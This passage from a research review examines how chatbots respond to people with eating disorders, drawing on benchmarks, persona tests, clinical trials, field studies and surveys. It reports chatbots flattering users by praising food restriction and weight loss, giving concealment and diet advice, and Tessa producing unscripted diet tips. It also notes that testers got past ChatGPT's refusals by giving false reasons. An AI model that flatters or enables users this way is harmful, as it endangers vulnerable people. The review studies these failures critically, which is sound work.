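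Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders, and that all of them did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. GeekWire adds that the eating-disorder scores clustered around a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and the lowest rates of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the danger was high but struggled with subtler signs. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information.

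A score near neutral could come from replies that neither help nor harm, or from good and bad replies that cancel out. GPT-5.2's mixed results suggest that at least some of its replies cancelled out. Dangerous advice in one reply can still harm a vulnerable person, even if other replies are kind.

GeekWire describes two of the failures. In one conversation, a model praised something the user had mentioned casually but a clinician would have recognised as a sign of disordered eating. In the other, a model gave practical help with concealing symptoms. Models handled concealment better than any other category in Wang's single-turn test, so a good average on that test doesn't rule out a serious failure in another.

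Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the company, told Axios that many systems "do fairly well when the risk is very explicit" but that almost all struggled with subtler signs. Eating disorders are especially hard to spot because people often present the behaviour as dieting, discipline or looking after their health, and friends may well admire them for it. The difficulty with subtler signs fits the single-turn tests, in which models gave safer answers to people who disclosed an illness. It is less clear that models handle eating disorders worse than suicide risk, because the clinicians wrote separate conversations for each subject and the ones about eating disorders may have been harder.

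Axios notes that leading AI laboratories pay mpathic to help improve their models. The company discloses that it may have tested its own clients' models, and says it holds every model to the same standard. It has reason to avoid embarrassing those clients, but also to find problems that it could be paid to fix. The specialists in this field also know one another, and Fitzsimmons-Craft, a co-author of Wang's study, endorsed the benchmark in the press release. Newer models have since replaced the three named here, so the scores describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

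### Conversations built from reported cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm, with three cases for each of six conditions, including anorexia. They used GPT-5 to expand each case into 120 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, so 360 of the 2,160 scenarios concerned anorexia.

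The link to real events looks weaker for anorexia than for the other conditions. The paper's sample case for suicide describes a particular child who died. Its sample case for anorexia describes characters on the Character.AI platform that posed as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides. It documents what the characters wrote but not what happened to anyone who read it, and it records the outcome as "potential reinforcement" of disordered eating.

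GPT-5 also wrote the user's side of each conversation in advance. After one or two ordinary messages, the anorexia conversations moved through four stages from a clinical model of the illness:

1. unease about food
2. severe restriction and denial
3. partial recovery, with distorted beliefs remaining
4. long-term illness with dangerous weight loss and other disorders

Each stage lasted three to five messages. The researchers sent the messages in sequence to four models: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3, and Euryale, a community-made model popular for role play and companionship. Each model received the whole conversation so far but no standing instructions from a developer. GPT-5-mini, acting as the LLM judge, then rated whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

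In the group of scenarios that were mainly about anorexia, the judge rated 10% of GPT-5's replies as making matters worse, compared with 19% for Gemma, 27% for Llama and 55% for Euryale. Euryale, which did worst, is the sort of model that people use for companionship.

Anorexia was still one of the best-handled conditions in the study, which seems to contradict mPACT-ED. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that the simulated users described their symptoms openly, even though GPT-5 had instructions to write indirect, gradual signs of distress. In one late-stage example, an older woman described physical signs of serious illness so plain that most people would see something was wrong without a specialist's help. All four models, even Euryale, directed people in such scenarios towards professional care.

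The failures tended to come earlier. Software sorted the 51,693 replies rated as harmful into groups with similar content, and one group of 6,535, labelled "Eating Disorder Enablement", came almost entirely from anorexia conversations. About 70% of these replies encouraged control over food, sometimes by celebrating a missed meal, and more than two-thirds of those came from the first two stages. The rest presented strict dieting as a good thing, and 60% of those came from the first stage alone. In one early exchange, Gemma congratulated a user for turning down food they hadn't planned to eat.

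Euryale produced nearly half of the group. GPT-5 produced only 8.5% of the harmful replies in the whole study, but 32% of those that presented strict dieting as positive, or about 620 replies. A model that responds well to obvious illness can evidently still praise the behaviour that leads to it when that behaviour looks like self-improvement. The labels are approximate because GPT-5-mini wrote them from 10 to 15 sample exchanges per group.

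A more serious weakness is that GPT-5-mini graded each reply without the earlier conversation. It was given only a description of the scenario, including the harm it was supposed to lead to. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did this to keep a model's previous replies from influencing the grade of the next one, but it meant that their study of long conversations could not detect harm that built up through a series of acceptable replies. The description of the harm may also have made some innocent replies look worse.

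The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may have favoured GPT-5. They argue that the other models' consistently poor results reflect real weaknesses, but a biased judge could produce the same pattern. They recommend grading by clinicians in future work, which would help distinguish real weaknesses from judge bias.

The scripted users also sent the same increasingly alarming messages regardless of what the chatbot wrote. The study therefore shows how models respond as an illness gets worse, but not whether their replies made it worse.

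### Teenage personas and persistent testers

In 2025, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds, including a girl who was unhappy with her appearance and fixated on losing weight. They prepared 20 questions for her, allowed up to two hours, and followed up on suggestions that ChatGPT made. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they found they could easily get an answer by giving a false reason for asking.

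ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave the girl a dangerously restrictive diet plan 20 minutes after the researchers opened the account. It gave advice on concealment at 25 minutes and on medication at 42 minutes. These times are only a rough measure of how quickly the safeguards failed, because they depend partly on what the tester asked and when. A more direct tester might have had the same answers in five minutes.

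The headline figure of 53% comes from a separate test that used single questions. The researchers sent the model each of the 60 questions written for the three teenagers 20 times and rated 638 of the 1,200 replies as harmful. Of those, 297 (47%) also suggested a follow-up, such as a customised diet plan, although only some of these suggestions encouraged further discussion of the harmful subject. Both percentages cover self-harm and substance abuse as well as eating disorders.

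The follow-up figure is useful because it shows how one bad answer could easily lead to several. In the recorded conversations, the researchers sometimes accepted the model's suggestions, as a curious teenager might. Pressing on after a refusal, by contrast, shows what a determined teenager could get, but one who isn't sure they should be asking might stop at the first refusal.

Sheen and colleagues' earlier test with scripted teenagers found milder problems, mainly healthy-eating advice that drifted into advice on eating less. This drift is closer to the subtle failures in mPACT-ED than to the responses the Center for Countering Digital Hate had to push for. The two persona tests used different models and took place more than a year apart, so the testers' persistence is only one possible reason for the difference.

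A persona's age can also affect the replies. Across all six conditions in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study, the odds that a reply helped rather than harmed were 14% higher for children, 7% higher for teenagers and 24% lower for elderly users than for adults. These differences are small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but they suggest that tests using only teenage personas could miss problems in replies to older people.

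Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on KORA, a child-safety benchmark from 2026. They report that KORA covers eight categories of risk and three age groups, and varies the child's motivation and the way the conversation works. Testing by age would also suit eating disorders, because a question about dieting may call for a different answer for a nine-year-old than for a 17-year-old. A general child-safety score could hide a chatbot's failure to make that distinction.

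### Does length itself make replies worse?

Schlosser told Axios that chatbots' advice tends to get worse in long conversations. Archiwaranguprok's results appear to show the opposite for GPT-5 and Gemma. Across the six conditions, GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% at the first stage to 93% at the fourth, and Gemma's rose from 44% to 68%. Euryale's stayed at about 26%.

But the simulated users' distress became more severe as the conversations went on. If models respond better to obvious danger, that improvement could hide a decline caused by the length of the conversation. Researchers would need long conversations in which the person's condition stayed the same to separate these effects.

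*MindEval* (2025), a test of general mental health support, comes closer to measuring the effect of length. One language model plays a patient with a detailed profile and backstory, and the model under test plays the clinician. An LLM judge then scores the conversation against criteria developed with clinical psychologists. The researchers checked the judge's scores against human ones. Sword Health (2025), the company behind the benchmark, tested 12 models and found that they performed worse in conversations of 40 turns than in conversations of 20.

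This is the best evidence here that longer conversations go worse, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. A simulated patient who talks for twice as long may reveal harder problems. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, even if its error rate stays constant. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one is 33% over 20 replies and 55% over 40.

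If replies get worse later in a conversation, starting a new conversation or reminding the model of its safety instructions might help. If the error rate is constant, neither would help much, and developers would have to make every reply safer or limit how long people talk about food.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) gives an example of real deterioration, again with a simulated patient who did not have an eating disorder. A Character.AI persona joined in the patient's dark metaphors, stopped offering more hopeful ways to see things and ended by confirming the patient's sense of worthlessness. This is the co-rumination that experts feared, though the example was a selected one. The study also found that ChatGPT checked for danger more often with specialised instructions than with none, so a product's standing instructions can change how such a conversation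 develops.

A test can use several turns without testing the effect of conversation length. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three OpenAI models by sending each the same scripts, with the same instructions and settings. This is a sound way to compare models, but every conversation lasted ten turns, so it doesn't test the effect of length. To do that, researchers could ask the same question about food at the start of a conversation, after ten ordinary exchanges and after 40, and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing when each was given. None of the tests described here does this for eating disorders.

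### How simulated users differ from real ones

Wang and colleagues abandoned their simulated users because they drifted. A model playing a patient can also exaggerate the illness. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that simulated patients behaved very consistently during a conversation but overstated the severity of the illness by 12% to 30%. Chatbots do better when danger is obvious, so exaggerated patients may make them look better at recognizing danger than they would be with real patients.

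Human testers may distort the results in the other direction by pushing harder than most users would. Clinicians playing patients are probably the best compromise, because they know how people with eating disorders talk and can react to an unexpected reply. But they are expensive and may give more clinical clues than a real user would.

All these tests are short compared with heavy use. The conversations in Archiwaranguprok's study averaged about 19 user messages. One real case the researchers cite, involving a plan to kill someone, ran to more than 5,000 messages. A few dozen turns can't show what happens when someone returns every night for months to a chatbot that remembers their weight goal, or gradually stops confiding in anyone else.

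Researchers could write a long history for a simulated user and load it into a chatbot's memory, but they would first need to know what real users' histories look like. Wang and colleagues found that real multi-turn conversations with reliable information about the user are hard to get. They recommend following human participants over time, with ethical review, instead of relying only on simulations. If participants were already ill, researchers would have to watch the conversations closely and step in when one became dangerous, so the conversations would be less like ordinary use.

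## Trials and field studies of chatbots built for eating disorders

Some research teams have studied real people, rather than simulated users, over days or months. They mostly tested chatbots built to help with eating disorders or body image, so their studies are the best evidence that a chatbot can do some good. Two of these chatbots, Tessa and WellnessBot, also gave people harmful replies.

### Preventing eating disorders in women at high risk

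One large trial tested Tessa, the chatbot that NEDA (the US National Eating Disorders Association) later offered to the public. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months. The women were 21 on average and 85% were White, according to the medical news site MDedge. The trial excluded women who already seemed to have an eating disorder, even a mild one.

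In the trial, Tessa followed a script that led each woman through an introduction and eight short conversations, ideally two a week, on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise and binge eating. The material came from Student Bodies, an older online programme that uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Student Bodies had worked better when a trained person gave users feedback, but the feedback cost too much to offer widely. The developers hoped that a chatbot could do part of that person's job.

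Concern about weight and shape fell further among the women who used Tessa, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen Tessa user would have improved more than a randomly chosen woman from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall symptoms also fell further at three months (by 0.29), but the difference was no longer statistically significant at six months. Tessa had no measurable effect on how far the women accepted the thin ideal, or on depression or anxiety.

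The result for new illness was more striking. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the Tessa group as on the waiting list at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six. If, as a made-up example, 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed well for three months, about 90 of every 100 Tessa users would have done so. That is a large benefit from a small change in concern about weight, though it is possible if many of the women were close to the threshold for a diagnosis. The six-month estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 3.59.

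Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sits on NEDA's board, told MDedge that the waiting-list comparison made it hard to know how Tessa compared with other kinds of help. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing yet, which can affect how they rate themselves. Online prevention programmes seem to work without a chatbot. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) cites a review in which prevention programmes, most of them online, reduced new cases by 38%. Much of Tessa's benefit could therefore have come from the Student Bodies material, and the trial didn't test whether the women would have done as well reading it on a web page.

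### A single session for people waiting for treatment

Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a rule-based chatbot, ED ESSI, with people who were already ill and waiting for treatment at outpatient psychology clinics in Australia. The chatbot gives a single 30-minute session on the effects of starvation, what keeps an eating disorder going and why regular eating helps recovery. Sixty people aged 16 and over completed the trial. Half used the chatbot, and the other half received links to information sheets on the same topics, which took about as long to read.

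Both groups started with an average of 4.0 on a standard questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms, which is scored from 0 to 6. After three months the chatbot group averaged 3.1 and the comparison group 3.7, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The chatbot group also improved more in anxiety and in how much the illness disrupted their lives. The paper's abstract includes depression among these improvements, but in the full results depression scores fell in both groups and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.251).

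Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether the same information has a stronger effect when delivered through conversation. If it does, that helps support tools, but it could also strengthen the effect of a chatbot's diet advice. The trial didn't isolate the effect of conversation, though, because ED ESSI also included videos, interactive exercises and an assessment. The researchers also didn't check how much of the material either group had taken in, and everyone knew which group they were in.

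Some of the later improvement probably came from therapy. By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 others. But the groups' symptoms had already begun to differ at one month (3.5 against 3.9), when about half of each group had started treatment, so therapy is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that early improvement made the chatbot users more likely to take up treatment. This is possible, but all nine people in the comparison group who hadn't started treatment cited cost as a reason, and a half-hour conversation can't change what someone can afford. Four of the nine also doubted that they could recover, and a chatbot might have helped with that doubt.

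Nobody reported being harmed, but doctors had already screened out people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Also, a trial with 30 chatbot users can only rule out harms that affect roughly one user in ten or more.

Researchers have tested at least two other chatbots in this field. Topity, which teaches short body-image exercises, produced small improvements in adolescents. Another chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to seek care. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested parts of it in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, but nobody had fully tested the finished version by mid-2026.

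### Therabot, a generative chatbot

Unlike ED ESSI and the version of Tessa in the trial, Therabot composes its own replies. Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing it since 2019. Jacobson also worked on Tessa.

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults in the United States with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high clinical risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. At eight weeks, according to Linardon, concerns about weight had fallen further in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

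The Therabot trial suggests that a chatbot can compose its own replies and still help people at risk of an eating disorder, at least on average. But they were only one of three groups among the trial's 210 participants, and the comparison was again with a waiting list. The team that built Therabot also ran the trial. Linardon calls for independent replication, longer follow-up and comparisons with other active treatments.

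Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) described participants in the Therabot trial as diagnosed with depression, anxiety "or an eating disorder". The participants in the eating-disorder group were only at high risk of one, as Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) correctly states. A reader of the earlier announcement could easily conclude that Therabot treats anorexia or bulimia, which the trial did not test.

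The 2025 announcement also reported that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional. That trust probably helps people open up, but it can also stop them from questioning a bad reply.

### Who answered the JEM survey

JEM is a rule-based chatbot that teaches people about eating disorders and offers exercises of under five minutes for managing thoughts and feelings. Its developers released it in Australia without a randomised trial because demand for support was high during the pandemic. Anyone can use it anonymously, and no human monitors the conversations.

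*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 230 survey responses from JEM's first six months in each country. Respondents were 13 to 64 years old, with an average age in the early twenties. About four-fifths were girls or women and 11% were nonbinary. The survey was voluntary and unpaid, and JEM recorded more than 8,000 sessions over the same periods, so the responses probably come from its more satisfied users.

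The most common reason people gave for using JEM was that they thought they might have an eating disorder (57%). About a quarter had struggled to find information elsewhere. Only 11% said they used it because chatbots don't judge, which is surprisingly few given how often researchers mention this as an attraction. Freedom from judgement may matter more in long personal conversations than in a tool for looking things up.

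Respondents gave JEM average satisfaction ratings of 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada, and 92% found the information they wanted. About two-thirds planned to seek further support. In separate surveys before and after the exercise on unhelpful thoughts, anxiety fell by 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale, but happiness hardly changed. The anxiety and happiness ratings were taken minutes apart, with no comparison group, so they can't show a lasting benefit. The survey also didn't measure eating-disorder symptoms.

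The researchers received no reports of harm. JEM's design makes the worst failures unlikely, because when the chatbot can't match a message to its script, it says so and gives contact details for crisis services. But an anonymous, voluntary survey is a poor way to find people who were harmed.

### Tessa's path from trial to shutdown

Before the trial results came out, Chan and colleagues studied how Tessa handled real conversations. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 messages. Only 210 had completed the study's screening survey, and the rest came through social media. Mental health professionals and psychology students read the transcripts every month, which took up to 60 hours in total.

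The team found that Tessa's biggest weakness was handling user answers its writers hadn't expected. The script often had a single cheerful reply for whatever the user wrote. Fitzsimmons-Craft recalled in her interview that this was how Tessa came to praise signs of extreme thinness. A user who hated their appearance and said they had no friends received the reply "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, another user gave a plainly dangerous one, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team changed that line to thank users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still didn't address the dangerous goal.

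Tessa's safety features also made mistakes. One user wrote that critical conversations about bodies were only hurting them, and Tessa flagged the message as possibly suicidal. It asked about suicidal thoughts, then got stuck in a loop until the user gave up and never came back.

After the repairs, the team read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. But in an earlier version of the abstract, Chan and colleagues reported no evidence that the repairs had improved users' outcomes. They advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after finishing a chatbot, because any change can introduce new faults. They also hoped to eventually use the conversations to build an AI-driven version.

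NEDA had helped fund the trial and agreed to put Tessa on its website. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that it was the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen. The plan was to launch in February 2022 and offer Tessa both to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. But the trial had excluded anyone who screened positive, so it provided no evidence that Tessa was safe or useful for them.

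By June 2023 Tessa was giving some users advice on dieting and weight loss that was not in its script. Users discovered the problem and reported it on social media. NEDA then shut Tessa down, and Sharp and colleagues knew of no public use of it between the shutdown and July 2026.

The harmful advice and the shutdown are well documented, but researchers disagree about what kind of system Tessa was. Choi and colleagues describe it as based on a large language model, while Linardon calls it rule-based. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that it was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. They cite the "great qualities" reply as an example of what can go wrong.

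That example doesn't support their argument very well. Chan and colleagues agree that Tessa was a hybrid, but in the version they studied, the AI helped choose among replies that people had written. They blamed the "great qualities" reply on the fixed script and used the AI to help correct it. Such a system can pick the wrong reply, but it can't write new diet tips, so the most likely explanation for the advice in 2023 is the reported switch to generated replies.

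Responsibility for the switch is also disputed. Tessa's supplier, called X2AI at the time of the trial, told reporters it had added generative AI as part of an upgrade, while NEDA said it had not known about or approved the change. Nobody seems to have published how many users received the harmful advice or what happened to them afterwards.

### WellnessBot and its ten-day field study

Choi and colleagues tested WellnessBot, a generative chatbot, with people who already had eating disorders, so their study is especially relevant to the claim that chatbots add risk. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether WellnessBot made anyone better or worse. But it provides a detailed record of what the chatbot told participants and how they reacted.

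The 26 participants were women aged 18 to 38. The researchers recruited them through online support communities and paid them about $75 each. Sixteen had bulimia, six had binge-eating disorder and four had anorexia. Half had a formal eating-disorder diagnosis, and the others identified themselves as having one of the disorders. Their average score on the questionnaire used in the ED ESSI trial was 4.33, slightly above the typical score for people with a diagnosis.

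Each woman first wrote a "wellness plan" that listed her recovery goals, ways of coping, personal triggers and warning signs. WellnessBot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 inside the messaging app Telegram and handled each message in four steps:

1. A faster model checked the message for any of the triggers or warning signs in the woman's plan.
2. If it found one, the software looked up the coping strategies and supportive people she had listed.
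3. The faster model also checked whether the message referred to past events, and the software retrieved related chats if it did.
4. GPT-4 wrote a reply using this information, the recent conversation and instructions to act as a mentor.

WellnessBot also sent a message at 9 p.m. to ask about progress, unless the woman had already been chatting that day.

Two researchers read all the plans before the study began and asked for changes to unsafe ones. One woman had listed losing weight as a goal and removed it at their request. A commercial diet coach would probably have built its advice around that goal.

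During the ten days, two researchers checked the conversations daily so they could step in if WellnessBot encouraged self-harm or endangered someone's life, which never happened. They left other harmful replies uncorrected until the final interviews to see how participants would respond. This is ethically uncomfortable, since women who were ill went days without a correction, but it also made the study more like ordinary use.

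The women exchanged an average of six pairs of messages a day with WellnessBot, or about 40 a week. Use varied widely, with a median of three pairs a day and a high of 104 from one woman in a single day. The women were paid volunteers who received a daily prompt, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much people use chatbots on their own.

### What participants valued

The women liked that they could talk to the chatbot at any time without being judged. One said she most liked that it focused on her and not on how other people were doing, unlike the online communities she used. Several were glad they could tell it about progress they couldn't share with friends or family.

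WellnessBot also brought some participants closer to other people. One woman with anorexia followed its suggestion to talk to her husband, who offered to help and looked into hospitals. They then started reading her chats together. Her conversations with the chatbot led her to share more with her husband, though such private conversations could also keep relatives from finding out about an illness.

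The researchers had introduced WellnessBot as a mentor and not an expert, but nine women saw it as a professional, such as a counsellor or therapist. Twelve saw it as a friend and five as a teacher. One imagined a teacher who was naturally thin, healthy and in control of her eating. This participant had evidently imagined a body she could compare with her own, although the chatbot has none.

Of the 25 women who answered the final questions, 20 rated WellnessBot as helpful and 22 wanted to keep using a chatbot like it. On a questionnaire about how people see their illness, they felt more confident in treatment and less concerned about the illness than before. The questionnaire doesn't measure symptoms, though Linardon describes this change as a reduction in symptoms. Feeling less concerned may be a relief to someone ashamed of binge eating, but it could be a bad sign in someone who already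 sees no problem with restricting food.

### The harmful replies and why nobody questioned them

Many of WellnessBot's harmful replies sounded kind, and many were sycophantic. It celebrated one woman's weight loss and praised a woman with anorexia for resisting an urge to eat. It reassured another woman about a meal while implying that one item in it was a bad choice. It recommended a food for being low in calories, and described a common effect of severe food restriction as a treatment strategy. It also agreed with a woman who angrily decided to stop dealing with the family conflict she saw as the cause of her illness.

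WellnessBot also brought up eating disorders when the user hadn't. When one woman said she was tired, it reminded her that she tended to binge when she was tired. When another was upset because her mother had got angry about a donation, it asked whether she had had any symptoms that day. The researchers had designed WellnessBot to detect triggers, and these replies may have been useful warnings, but they also show that a chatbot with a memory can turn an ordinary conversation into one about an eating disorder.

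None of the women questioned a reply during the study or reported any harm in the interviews, even though the researchers had warned them beforehand that WellnessBot might give harmful advice. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the women's partial understanding of AI. Most knew it learned from large amounts of data and assumed the data was reliable. One thought its advice must include the experience of people who had recovered. Another came to rely less on Google because WellnessBot's answers fitted her situation better, so she saw fewer sources that might have contradicted it.

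The illness may be another reason. Praise for eating less won't sound wrong to someone who is trying to eat less, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help her recognize which replies to doubt. The good replies probably also made the bad ones more convincing.

Before the study, four researchers in digital health and language models, none with an eating disorder, tried WellnessBot for two weeks while pretending to have one. They also missed the problem, and their only major complaint was that the chatbot replied too slowly. The team found the harmful replies when it analysed the chat logs. Its paper gives examples but no count, so readers can't tell from it how common such replies were.

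### Why helpful and harmful results can both be true

A trial measures how a group changes on average, so it can miss the individual replies that could do harm, which reviewers look for in transcripts. Tessa's reviewers found harmful praise in its replies, yet the programme later reduced concern about weight in a randomised trial. A few bad replies may matter a great deal to one user while barely changing the average.

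The chatbots also differed in ways that affect the risk of harm. ED ESSI and JEM can only give replies that clinicians and people with experience of eating disorders helped to develop. Therabot and WellnessBot are both generative. Therabot's developers had spent years on it, while WellnessBot was a research prototype that used an existing OpenAI model with added instructions. Without a direct comparison, there is no way to tell how much the extra work on Therabot contributed.

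The people in these studies did not represent everyone at risk. Tessa's trial excluded people with an eating disorder, Therabot's participants had not developed one, and ED ESSI's had already asked for treatment. WellnessBot's participants wanted support with recovery. Only 14 people in the ED ESSI and WellnessBot studies had anorexia, which is perhaps the eating disorder that people are most likely to see as part of who they are. Someone with anorexia who wants to lose more weight is unlikely to volunteer for any of these studies, but may well ask a chatbot for help losing it.

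Researchers also gave participants some protection that ordinary users don't have. They removed a dangerous goal from a wellness plan, read transcripts and fixed bad replies. ED ESSI could alert staff if a user seemed to be at risk, though the only alert during the trial was accidental. The trials therefore tested chatbots with human oversight, which may partly explain why the chatbots did well.

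Follow-up lasted six months for Tessa, three months for ED ESSI and eight weeks for Therabot. Eating disorders often last for years, so these trials could miss a benefit that fades or a harm that develops slowly, such as growing reliance on a chatbot for decisions about food. The Tessa and Therabot trials used waiting lists as controls, so they compared each chatbot with no immediate help rather than with a good website, a self-help book or a conversation with a friend.

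### Why a trial result applies only to the system tested

The successful trials provide little evidence about general-purpose chatbots. Tessa's eight conversations followed a fixed order, and clinicians had decided what each should achieve. With ChatGPT or Gemini, the user decides what the conversation is for. Someone could talk about body image and then ask for a strict diet, and the good results from Tessa's trial would not help predict the chatbot's answer.

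Even a specialised generative tool needs its own evidence. Linardon describes one that advises parents who are helping a child with anorexia to eat at home. It answered 92% of 477 invented questions appropriately, which is a good score, but about 38 answers fell short, and the test didn't measure whether the advice helped families.

Sharp, Torous and West warn that results from a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI chatbot, or from one version of an AI chatbot to the next. A small correction to a script affects only the replies that use the corrected line, but a new language model can change every reply, including those that were safe before. Users may not notice the change.

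Wider release also reveals harms that a trial is too small to detect. Even if none of the 352 women who used Tessa in the trial had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been close to 1%, or nearly 100 people in every 10,000 users. That possibility alone was a reason to monitor Tessa closely after its release. Once its supplier added generated replies, the public was using a system that the trial had never tested.

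## Surveys, clinical reports and cases from everyday use

Outside trials, people mostly use general-purpose chatbots, and nobody checks the replies. Surveys show that many young people ask these chatbots about their feelings and that most of them don't tell anyone. Much less is known about people with eating disorders. The most direct figures come from one German hospital clinic, and the rest of the evidence is mainly clinicians' warnings, press reports and studies of body image.

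### How many people ask chatbots for mental health advice

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 25.0% among girls and women, and 24.1% among people aged 18 to 21. Eating disorders are most common in young women, so many vulnerable people have probably used chatbots this way. However, the researchers didn't ask about diagnoses or food.

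The 19.2% includes both someone who asked once how to calm down before an exam and someone who confides in a chatbot every night. About 43% of users asked for advice at least monthly, or 8% of all young people in the survey. Daily or almost daily users made up about 1%.

A 2024 survey by the same team, with slightly different wording, found that 13.1% of young people had asked for such advice. In RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), one of the researchers wrote that the increase should end any illusion that this is "a speculative problem". The survey shows that young people ask chatbots for this kind of help, but it didn't measure whether the advice harmed them.

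*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites one US survey in which 24% of adults had used a language model for mental health support, and another in which nearly 49% of chatbot users with an ongoing psychological condition had done so. The share among everyone with such a condition would be lower, because the second survey left out people who don't use chatbots.

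Chat records make this use look much rarer. Bernaerts and colleagues describe an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025, in which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. A similar analysis of Claude in spring 2026 found that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of conversations, and that 27% of those, or about 1.6% of all conversations, were about health and wellness. The records and the surveys can both be right, since a person may use a chatbot for schoolwork every day and ask it about their feelings once a month. The "health and wellness" category is also too broad to show how many people asked about food or weight.

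### Patients with eating disorders at a German clinic

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of adults arriving for a first visit at a university hospital's psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. All had at least one diagnosed mental disorder. Of the 812 who answered the main question, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

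Of the 193 patients with an eating disorder, 75 (39%) had used a chatbot, compared with 27% of the other patients. Age explains most of the gap, because younger patients used chatbots more. After adjustment for age, sex, education and other diagnoses, patients with eating disorders had almost the same odds of using a chatbot as the other patients (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.50). The interval is wide, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

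These results don't clearly show that the illness itself draws people to chatbots. The unadjusted figure is still the better one for estimating how many patients are exposed. If other clinics are similar, clinicians can expect about two in five adults who arrive with an eating disorder to have asked a chatbot about their mental health.

Relevant use could be higher than this. The question was about consulting a chatbot on mental health, and someone who sees weight loss as just a personal goal may not think of a diet plan as mental health advice. The study also left out teenagers, the age group in which many eating disorders begin.

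ChatGPT was by far the most popular product, named by 62% of users, although the question gave it as the example. Hardly anyone named a chatbot built for mental health. The good trial results for Tessa and Therabot therefore concern products that almost none of these patients used.

One hundred patients answered an open question about what they had used chatbots for. Four described tracking calories or getting help to lose weight. One wrote of "self-optimization (losing weight), still ongoing, since I have bulimia". Diel and colleagues interpret these answers as reflecting symptoms of anorexia nervosa, but this patient named bulimia. The patient evidently knew their diagnosis and still described losing weight as self-improvement. They didn't say whether they had told the chatbot about the bulimia, which could have made a large difference to its replies.

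These four answers confirm that some patients use chatbots in the way that worried the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed. About 26 of the 100 people who replied had an eating disorder, but the answers can't be used to estimate how common this use is, because replying was voluntary and the people who sorted the answers didn't see the diagnoses. The researchers also didn't see the chats, and the chatbots may have refused or urged caution.

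### Help in a crisis and help in general

Of the 58 patients with eating disorders who answered a question about crises, 40 had used a chatbot during one. Fifteen found it helpful and 25 did not. A slightly smaller share of other patients found it helpful (24 of 81), but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, patients with eating disorders gave chatbots slightly lower ratings overall, especially for making them feel emotionally understood. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so their answers could cover anything from a bad argument to suicidal thoughts.

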